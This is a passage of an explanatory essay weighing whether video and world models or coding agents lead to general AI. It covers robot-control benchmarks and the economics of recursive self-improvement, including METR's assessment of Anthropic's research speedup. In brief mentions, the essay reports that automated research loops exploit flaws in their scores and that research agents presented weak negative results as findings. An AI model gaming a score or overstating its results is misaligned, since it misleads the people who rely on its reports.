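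A language model rewrites the prompt before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this rewriter probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so the video model probably solved those itself. But when Gemini received the mazes as text, it did better than Veo 3 on small ones and fell behind only on 9×9 mazes. A video model may therefore have an advantage in spatial problems, which is narrower than a general ability to reason. Veo's failures included instructions for folding laundry and a plan for moving a sofa through a small door, both of which a household robot might need.

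### Looking right and being right

Wiedemer and colleagues show examples of Veo 3 handling buoyancy, air resistance and reflections, but they didn't measure its physics systematically, saying that other tests already do. Three of them had helped make one of those tests, described in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). Motamed and colleagues had video generators continue clips of real physical events, then compared the results with what happened next. The models, which included Sora, had a very limited grasp of physics, and the realism of their videos was unrelated to how well they predicted events. The scores are out of date because the models predate Veo 3, but the lack of a link between realism and accuracy is a good reason not to judge a model's physics by its best videos.

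Testing a model on unfamiliar situations is harder, because few outsiders know what a commercial model trained on. In *How far is video generation from world model*, Kang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training their own models on simulated shapes that moved and collided according to simple laws. The models predicted almost perfectly when the test resembled the training data, and they got better at new combinations of familiar elements with more training. But they failed when a quantity such as speed fell outside the training range. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching it by colour first, then size, then speed.

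That order makes no physical sense, since a ball's colour doesn't affect where it goes, but it does make sense for a model that has only learned which videos tend to look alike. Real video is far more varied than Kang and colleagues' simulations, so fewer situations will fall outside a large model's training data. This could make the weakness harder to notice without removing it.

Garrido and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, using a method from research on babies, who look longer at events that seem impossible. They showed each model two similar clips, one of them physically impossible, for example because an object vanishes behind a screen. A model that has learned that objects persist should have a higher prediction error on the impossible clip. V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2,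 did well on this kind of test, while models that predict pixels and language models that accept video were closer to chance. LeCun co-wrote the paper, so the comparison comes from people who favour V-JEPA's design. The test also measures only whether a model detects that something is wrong, which is easier than predicting exactly what will happen.

Another way to test whether a model has learned how a world works, and not only how it looks, is to let a person act inside it. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks, such as building a small wall, in several models of the game Minecraft. In a model called Oasis, the person would place a few blocks and a large structure would appear. This looked plausible, since people often build large structures in Minecraft, but it didn't follow from what the player had done. The person completed 5 of the 16 tasks in Oasis and 14 in the researchers'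 own model, Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4 still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### Practising in an imagined world

Dreamer 4 is also the best-documented case of an agent that learns inside a generated world. It trained on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, along with their recorded mouse and keyboard actions. It learned to predict how the game responds to those actions, then to imitate the players and recognize success. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, without playing the real game.

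Dreamer 4 found a diamond in seven of 1,000 hour-long games (0.7%). Experienced players take about 20 minutes on average to find one. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, a necessary step towards a diamond, in 29% of games. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images with far more computing power, made one in 11% of games after learning to imitate the same players. Part of Dreamer 4's lead came from its imagined practice, but it was already ahead when both agents had only imitated people.

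So predicting video taught the model something useful for decisions. But Dreamer 4 had the advantage of learning to predict from all the recordings, while the Gemma agent trained only on the parts relevant to the tasks. Both were tested on the game they had trained on, so the result doesn't show that what Dreamer 4 learned would help it outside that game.

Another experiment bears on the dispute over whether a model can learn from watching alone. Hafner and colleagues kept all the video but removed most of the record of the players' actions. With actions for only 100 hours, Dreamer 4 got between 85% and all of the benefit of having the full record, depending on how they measured the accuracy of its predictions. When it had actions for only one of the game's three regions, it got 76% to 80% of the benefit in the other two, which look very different. This supports the hope of Germanidis and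 others that models can learn mostly from ordinary video. But the model still needed some recorded actions, and it is easy to learn what actions do in a game where a key press always does the same thing.

Genie's worlds are much more varied, so in principle an agent could practise in settings as different as a kitchen and a forest. But Hafner and colleagues, who work for the same company, wrote in September 2025 that Genie 3 and similar models still struggled with the exact physics of how objects interact, which made them less useful for training. They couldn't test Genie 3 on their Minecraft tasks because a player could only move the camera and press one general-purpose "interact" button. An agent can learn to find its way around such a world, but not skills that require handling objects precisely, such as tying a knot.

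### Planning with a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 needed a second stage of training before it could control a robot. Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and records of the gripper's movements. The predictor uses the current view and a possible movement to predict the representation of the next view.

The system then plans by trial and error. Given a picture of the goal, it samples 800 possible movements, predicts where each would lead, and keeps those whose predicted representation is closest to that of the goal. It samples again around those, repeats this ten times, carries out the resulting movement and looks at the scene again.

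The table shows how often V-JEPA 2 succeeded in one of the two laboratories, alongside two other systems that the researchers adapted to the same arm. Octo learned to imitate recorded robot movements. Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generation model, had trained on 20 million hours of video, about twenty times as much as V-JEPA 2. Each figure is based on ten attempts.

| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
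| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |

With only ten attempts, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. V-JEPA 2 also had a higher success rate at placing the box than at grasping it in the separate grasping test, even though placing a box requires grasping it first. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) points out that tests on real robots rarely use more than 25 attempts per condition, which is too few to distinguish systems with similar performance. The gap between V-JEPA 2 and the others on the cup is too large to be explained by the small number of attempts.

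The comparison with Cosmos seems to support LeCun's design, since Cosmos had seen more video and did worse. But Cosmos considered only a tenth as many possibilities for each movement. Even so, it took four minutes to choose one, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, which made V-JEPA 2 about 150 times faster per possibility. Cosmos might have done better with an equal number of possibilities, but it would then have needed about forty minutes per movement, too long to be of much use in a robot. Its developers might also have got better results from it, since Assran and colleagues believe nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before.

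Researchers did much of the planning for V-JEPA 2. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied pictures of the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished result. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Planning further ahead is difficult because errors build up from one prediction to the next and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps.

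### Using video models to control robots

Robotics companies now build on video in several ways. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* distinguishes vision-language-action models, which start from a model that learned to describe pictures in words, from world-action models, which start from one that learned to predict video. *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explores video pretraining as an alternative to vision-language-action models. Video is appealing because it shows movement, which captions mostly leave out.

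Ordinary video is difficult to use for robot control because it has no record of motor commands. According to *From Video to Action*, by the robot maker 1X, one model generates a video of the robot doing the task, and a separate model works out which movements would produce that video. Nvidia's DreamDojo infers what must have changed between each pair of frames and uses that in place of the missing command. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports that Nvidia trained the model this way on 44,000 hours of first-person video of people, before further training on a particular robot.

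Runway's Praxis-1 predicts a robot's movements from camera views, the robot's state and a description of the task. Runway calls the model "state-of-the-art" on its product page, but gives no success rates there. The weights are free to download, so independent tests should be possible.

NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* claims that world-action models need fewer demonstrations than vision-language-action models to learn to control a new robot, and adapt better to unfamiliar surroundings. NVIDIA trained its own Cosmos 3 on 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million samples of actions. The company is describing its own product, but there is a little evidence in its favour. In a simulated test called RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's researchers measured a success rate of 36.8% for a small Cosmos 3 model and 28.0% for π0.5, a well-known vision-language-action model. The models differ in more than their use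 of video, so the test can't show that video caused the higher success rate.

World models may also be useful for testing robots. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* tests different control models inside a generated world and checks whether they rank in the same order as in reality. It doesn't claim to predict how often each would succeed. Ranking is a sensible use of an imperfect world model, because an error that makes every task a bit too easy could leave the order unchanged.

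### A general model that controls robots

The best result on RoboLab-120 counts against the idea that robots need a model built around video. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), Nvidia's researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot without any fine-tuning on robot data. It succeeded 74.8% of the time when it could work as a coding agent and 66.3% when it controlled the robot directly. The best specialized model on the public leaderboard scored 51.0%, though Nvidia's team didn't run that model. OpenAI told reporters that its researchers began the year expecting robotics to depend on video models like Sora, but changed their minds when general models worked.

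This shows that a model can control a simulated arm quite well without a separate stage of learning to predict video for robots. It doesn't show that text and code are enough, because Astra can also process images. Astra is also slow and expensive. When it controlled the robot directly, it took almost 19 seconds per decision, while the specialized models took milliseconds. As a coding agent, it used $36.40 of computing for each success.

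Its strengths are also uneven. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks on which Astra briefly had the highest average score. Astra did very well on tasks that need some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialized models had the opposite pattern, and a few more precision tasks could have changed which model ranked first.

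A later benchmark shows a similar weakness. Nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine steered perfectly around a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts overall.

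The control software may explain some of this. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the company Robocurve let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at once. With no change to the model, its success at standing three bottles upright rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. But faster control won't necessarily solve grasping, because a hand needs to respond to an object that is already slipping.

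Video training seems to produce physical skill, at least within the range of situations a model has seen. Learning to predict Minecraft seems to have helped Dreamer 4 play it, and V-JEPA 2 learned to control a robot arm with far less robot data than video. But the results suggest that much of the knowledge needed to decide what to do can come from sources other than video, and the case for training on video is strongest for quick, precise movement. Even there, most of the specialized models that beat Astra on precision weren't part of a controlled comparison, and some got their skill from robot data rather than video of people.

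### Does video teach anything beyond the physical?

None of these results shows that training on video makes a model better at mathematics, science or planning in words. Wiedemer and colleagues' mazes come closest, since finding a path is a kind of planning, but the whole problem is visible in the first frame. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and the combined model did very well for its size on questions about videos. But the ability to answer in words came from the language model, and all the questions were about something on screen. Tong and colleagues tested performance on text directly and found that adding video to the training made almost no difference.

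It is also hard to see how V-JEPA 2's planning skill would carry over to business decisions, because it needs an image of the goal and a way to measure how close each predicted scene comes to it. A company that wants to enter a new market has no such image, and the representation of a camera frame doesn't include what customers think of a price. A developer could apply the same method by building an encoder for markets and training a predictor on business records, but nothing the model had learned from video of cups and boxes would help.

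Hassabis's hope that AI systems will plan in pictures is more plausible for parts of science that deal with shapes and movement. Whether one molecule fits into another is a spatial problem, so a model that has learned about space might help a chemist solve it. Supporting the larger claim would require showing that a model trained on ordinary video solves such problems better than one trained with the same computing power on scientific papers and simulations.

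## Could a model that writes code improve AI until the other abilities follow?

Practice at programming seems to teach a model little about law or medicine, and can't teach it what a slipping cup feels like. But a programming model could be the route to general AI if it helps researchers find out how to train those abilities. The statistician I. J. Good took this idea to its extreme in 1965, arguing that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, so there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that the explosion may not follow, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

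### How coding could lead to the rest

Improving a model takes a lot of programming. Researchers write code to train trial models, debug crashed runs, and analyse the results. If a coding agent does much of this, the same researchers can try more ideas. Some of those ideas let a developer reach a given level of ability with less computing power, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such gains cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. These gains make the next model better, including at programming, and the cycle repeats.

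AI has done small parts of this work for years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists examples from before coding agents existed, including better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way of multiplying matrices in 2022.

A model that writes code could help build other AI abilities even if its coding skill doesn't transfer to them. Suppose researchers want a robot hand that tightens its grip when an object starts to slip. An agent that has never processed a touch signal can write the simulator, clean up the sensor recordings and run a hundred versions of the training program. The controller learns about slipping from the recordings.

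The argument is a reason to build good coding agents, but not necessarily for every developer to put software first. A robotics company can rent an agent from Anthropic and spend its own money on robots. The agent's developer gets an advantage only if it keeps its best models to itself for a while, as Anthropic does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three unreleased models that Anthropic trained between July and October 2026 and has been using internally.

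### How much does faster coding speed up research?

If coding takes up a fraction $p$ of research time and AI makes it $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

If coding takes five days of a ten-day research project, an agent that codes ten times faster cuts those five days to half a day. The project then takes 5.5 days, so research goes 1.82 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other five days of work would remain. If coding took eight of the ten days, the same agent would make research 3.6 times faster, and instant coding would make it five times faster.

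This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) reports an example from the company. Agents now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

A shortage of chips is harder to fix. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Nearly all the rest went into experiments. An agent that writes experiments faster doesn't help much if there aren't enough chips to run them.

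But the law applies only if researchers keep doing the same mix of work, and they may not. If coding takes almost no time, a researcher can test five versions of an idea and spend less time thinking about which is best. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses this point to interpret Anthropic's claim that its engineers merge eight times as much code a day as they did before coding agents. If half of the work were something other than code, and every project needed a fixed amount of it, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. Eightfold growth therefore means that people have moved towards work that uses more code. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output.

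Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with that conclusion, which depends on a line of code being worth as much as before. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. An agent can write a long program where a person would have written a short one, and people use agents' code for things they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand.

### When would progress keep speeding up by itself?

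A team that doubles its speed and stays there has made a large gain, but only once. Good's explosion requires the speed to keep rising. The term "recursive self-improvement" doesn't separate the two cases well. According to a note by METR (2026), some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for research with no people in it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even though the developer adds no researchers and no computing power. They derive this condition:

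$$r \times u \times c > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort, which includes people, experiments and AI agents. The term $u$ is how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and $c$ is how much more capable a model becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises. The product of all three is the further percentage gain in efficiency that follows from a 1% gain. If it is greater than 1, each gain is larger than the one before.

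Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. They put $c$ at about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI score by $6.5 \times \ln 2$, or about 4.5 points. The condition then holds only if $u$ is above $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to add about 15% to research effort. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

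To estimate the real value, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, a figure from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The gain is then $\ln 4/16$, or about 9% per point. At this rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would add about 48% to research effort, but finding the next doubling in the same amount of time would take 100% more. Progress would slow unless the developer added people or chips.

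The result could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure is twofold, each point has added only about 4%. But in one of the estimates they list, algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. That would make $r$ about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. The 9% is also an average over the whole period, and newer models probably help with research much more than the early ones did.

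The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while by Cunningham and colleagues' figures it would have to be less than twice as strong. Both say that better data could change their minds, and the gap between their estimates suggests that nobody can yet measure the loop's strength well.

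The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, cited in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, find that AI has been progressing faster but that each unit of progress has also cost more. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Gains may also run out in the parts of the work where AI helps most. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and agents make one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half and then stops falling, however good the agents get at that step. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of "growth spurt" to be common. While it is happening, a growth spurt could look the same as the start of an explosion to someone measuring it.

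Some algorithms also show their full benefit only in large training runs. If that continues, the assumption of fixed computing power matters a great deal, because better algorithms would eventually need more chips to be of any use. But computing power isn't fixed in practice, since a better model brings in revenue that pays for more chips. This second loop could keep progress accelerating even if the first is too weak, but only as fast as companies can build data centres and power stations.

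### What the companies say about their own research

Nearly all the data on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat smaller.

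Anthropic also tests each new model on a specific research task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. These figures depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone.

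Anthropic also had Claude agents work on an open question in AI safety, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

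Most people think the ability agents lack is judgement about what to try next, and Anthropic's evidence on it is mixed. The company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would do instead. A Claude model that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice was already good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, so their advice is useful only if the researcher can tell which decisions are bad.

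In September 2026, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" and put the share at 26%, based on ratings by its own models. That month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The company aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. The spending shows that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth paying for, but the chart doesn't measure what the research produced.

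None of these companies claimed at that point that the pace of progress had doubled. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, found no sustained twofold acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the card estimated progress at no less than 1.5 times the earlier pace, and that the later card for Haiku 5.5 estimated it at about 1.7 times.

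### What outsiders have found

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR had experienced programmers do some of their tasks with AI and some without, and the tasks done with AI took 19% longer. In a later round (METR, 2026), programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more, and new recruits took about 4% less. The true benefit may be larger, because the later trial missed some of the programmers and tasks with the most to gain. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, they reported working three times as fast with AI but producing work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

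The most important outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

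The main measurement is how fast Anthropic's models gain points on the company's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, they have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause this. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, employees said that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

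There are several reasons to be careful with the figure of 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored lower than they deserved, which would make the recent rise look steeper. The index also consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, where AI-assisted research is likely to help most.

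Outsiders can't examine the evidence themselves either. METR says Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, but he accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report from Anthropic.

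Anthropic's earlier public statements seem to have somewhat understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that gave a central estimate just below 2 and said Anthropic might plausibly have passed 2 already. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

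After a doubling, the pace of research could keep rising or could already be near its limit. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it alone raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8. Amdahl's law gives almost exactly the same figure when coding is half the work and becomes ten times faster, and in that case the pace is already close to its limit. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that the size of the acceleration so far is weak evidence about whether it will continue. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding. Several well-known forecasters still came to expect powerful AI sooner because of METR's report, as thezvi describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

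### Can agents do research by themselves?

METR mostly measured people working with AI. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents can do alone. It used the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and more for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would for the conference. They had spent months on the same question, so they could tell whether the agent had made any progress.

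The agents did all the engineering without help. Their papers got overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and both reviewers clearly rejected them. The agents began with ideas much like those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

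The agents asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The comments raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found, but the agents didn't know how to fix them. They mostly added caveats to the paper when they needed to design a better experiment.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Opus 4.8 is also no longer among the strongest models. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same problems appeared, but OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. A single new model could also do much better on this kind of test.

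The results don't conflict with METR's. Agents can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them, and METR found that Anthropic's research advances mainly through people who use AI as an assistant. The difference matters for general capability because, as long as people choose the questions, AI-assisted research will produce the abilities that people decide to look for.

### Vision, world models and robots

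The loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe needs only the abilities that help with AI research, which they call narrow capabilities. They distinguish these from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. In their equations, narrow capabilities can accelerate for a long time while broad ones improve at the old rate. For example, a model could become extraordinarily good at making training programs run faster and still be unable to do a physical task such as folding a towel.

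Automated research could help more with a missing ability when an agent can find out quickly and cheaply whether an idea worked. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* (bhavsarpratik) describes a simple research loop that tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model overnight. It kept 20, which together cut the training time by 11%. A success rate of 3% is fine when each attempt takes minutes and a program scores it. The same article warns that such loops will exploit any flaw in the score.

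Vision looks like the easiest of the three. There are plenty of pictures, and people have labelled many of them, so a program can check whether a model has found, for example, the crack in a pipe. An agent could try hundreds of ways of training an encoder and keep the best.

World models are harder for a coding agent to improve. The agent can easily measure how well a model predicts the next second of a video, but researchers who compared generated videos with real events found that visual realism was unrelated to correct physics. An agent rewarded for realism might therefore make the videos look better without improving their physics. Each experiment also needs far more computing power than training a small language model.

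A coding model has already improved how robots learn. In 2023, researchers led by Nvidia built Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions, the small programs that score a simulated robot's attempts during reinforcement learning, and revised them based on the training results. Its reward functions worked better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, and a simulated hand learned to spin a pen. GPT-4 had no such skill itself. It only improved the scoring of the huge number of simulated attempts from which the hand learned.

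Eureka's success depended on a simulator that could run those attempts quickly. Testing on real robots is much slower. Researchers need roughly 400 attempts with each of two controllers to tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one. At two minutes an attempt, that takes one robot arm about 27 hours, however fast an agent wrote the controllers. A company can buy more arms, but money and floor space limit how many. Agents may help most by building better simulators, though somebody still has to check those against real objects.

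Some knowledge also has to come from records that don't exist yet, such as measurements of the force a baker uses on dough. An agent could design a glove with sensors and write its software, but bakers would have to wear the glove for a few months. Anthropic accepts this limit for medicine, where learning what a drug does over decades requires waiting, however intelligent the AI is. It still says robotics "might quickly follow" once AI can improve itself, but gives little argument for this.

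### Would automated research find what is missing?

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how people who want to automate research first would solve the problem of missing data. AI would first become good enough at coding and research to automate its own development. It would then use artificial data and practice environments to develop a learning method as efficient as a person's. A model with such a method could learn a new field from a few examples, as an apprentice baker does, so the shortage of recordings would matter much less. Nobody would have to solve robotics separately, because the same learning method would work there too.

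The answer then depends on whether automated research can discover efficient learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, in which models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to producing major results in about three years. He argues that both fields reward persistence because they contain many easy gains that nobody has had time to collect. Anthropic similarly says that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. It adds that models may eventually acquire "research taste", as they have other skills they once lacked. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further in November 2026, warning that AI could soon contribute more to progress in nearly every field than the best people do, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI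 Race Grow*.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker than Patel suggests. A computer can check even a strange formal proof in seconds, but nobody can check that quickly whether a new learning method will still work in a model a thousand times larger. Anthropic's own result on supervising stronger models, for example, didn't carry over cleanly.

The opposite view is that automated search will keep improving the present approach but miss the idea that is needed. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that fast gains on tests come from researchers who notice that current techniques can handle a new test and then put all their effort into it. Agents can take over that work, but it leaves out whatever current techniques can't handle. Hassabis's list of what is missing, which includes continual learning and better memory, is mostly things that have no simple score. Consistent with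 this view, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested kept patching an approach that wasn't working.

Efficient learning may be easier to score than it sounds, so this question isn't settled. A researcher can give a model a new game and count how many attempts it needs, and ARC-AGI-3 already does something close to that. An agent could then search for training methods that lower the number. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that a narrow system trying to do better on a benchmark might happen to find a very efficient way of learning that then helps everywhere.

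The loop is the best argument for putting software first, because it could work even if learning to program taught a model nothing else, and METR's findings suggest that at least one company is already benefiting from it. But it is a much clearer argument for using coding agents in every kind of AI research than for delaying work on video or robots. If physical trials and recordings are the slowest part, a developer that expects its agents to transform robotics in 2028 has good reason to start running those trials and making those recordings now.

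## What have the developers' choices led to so far?

AI developers have been spending billions of dollars on these competing beliefs, but their results are weak evidence for which belief is right, because the companies differ in much more than their views on code and video. OpenAI gave up a video product, Google was strong in multimodal work and had to catch up in code, and poolside bet on code from the beginning.

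### OpenAI without Sora

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the Sora app, its website and the interface that let other companies use the model. OpenAI had introduced the first Sora model in early 2024 and the app in September 2025. According to Axios, the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but downloads had dropped 45% by January. The closure ended a deal in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion.

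A week earlier, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told employees that the company was pausing its "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* gives several reasons for closing Sora that are unrelated to how to build general AI. Sora lost money, and it drew complaints about deepfakes and copyright while OpenAI was considering a stock market listing. A company that firmly believed video was a route to general AI could have closed it for the same reasons.

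Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The closure may have helped by freeing computing power, but outsiders don't know how much it freed or what OpenAI did with it.

The robotics results are more informative because they went against OpenAI's expectations. Sora's researchers stayed on to work on world simulation for robots, but Astra, a general model, was the one that did so well with a simulated arm. Giving up the video product evidently didn't stop OpenAI from making progress on at least some physical tasks.

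### Google catches up in code

In April 2026, Google DeepMind formed a team under Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run pretraining, to improve its Gemini models' programming skills. Google's own researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. Sergey Brin wrote in an internal memo that Google must "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", and he required every Gemini engineer to use agents for complex work. He told employees that better coding was a step towards AI that can improve itself.

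Google later reorganized the team and broadened its work. The Information reports that the new goal was to change how Google trains its models so that they would get better at both coding and other tasks, such as creating presentations.

In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said its models were "very capable" on text, multimodality, voice, audio and reasoning, but admitted they were "a bit behind" on agentic coding, tool use, following instructions and long tasks. Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Is ‘A Bit Behind’ On Agentic Coding* reports that he blamed the gap on Google having lacked a coding product that would supply data from developers' everyday work. If he is right, the gap reflects Google's lack of coding customers more than the limits of multimodal training, which makes it weaker evidence against the idea that training on images and sound greatly improves planning.

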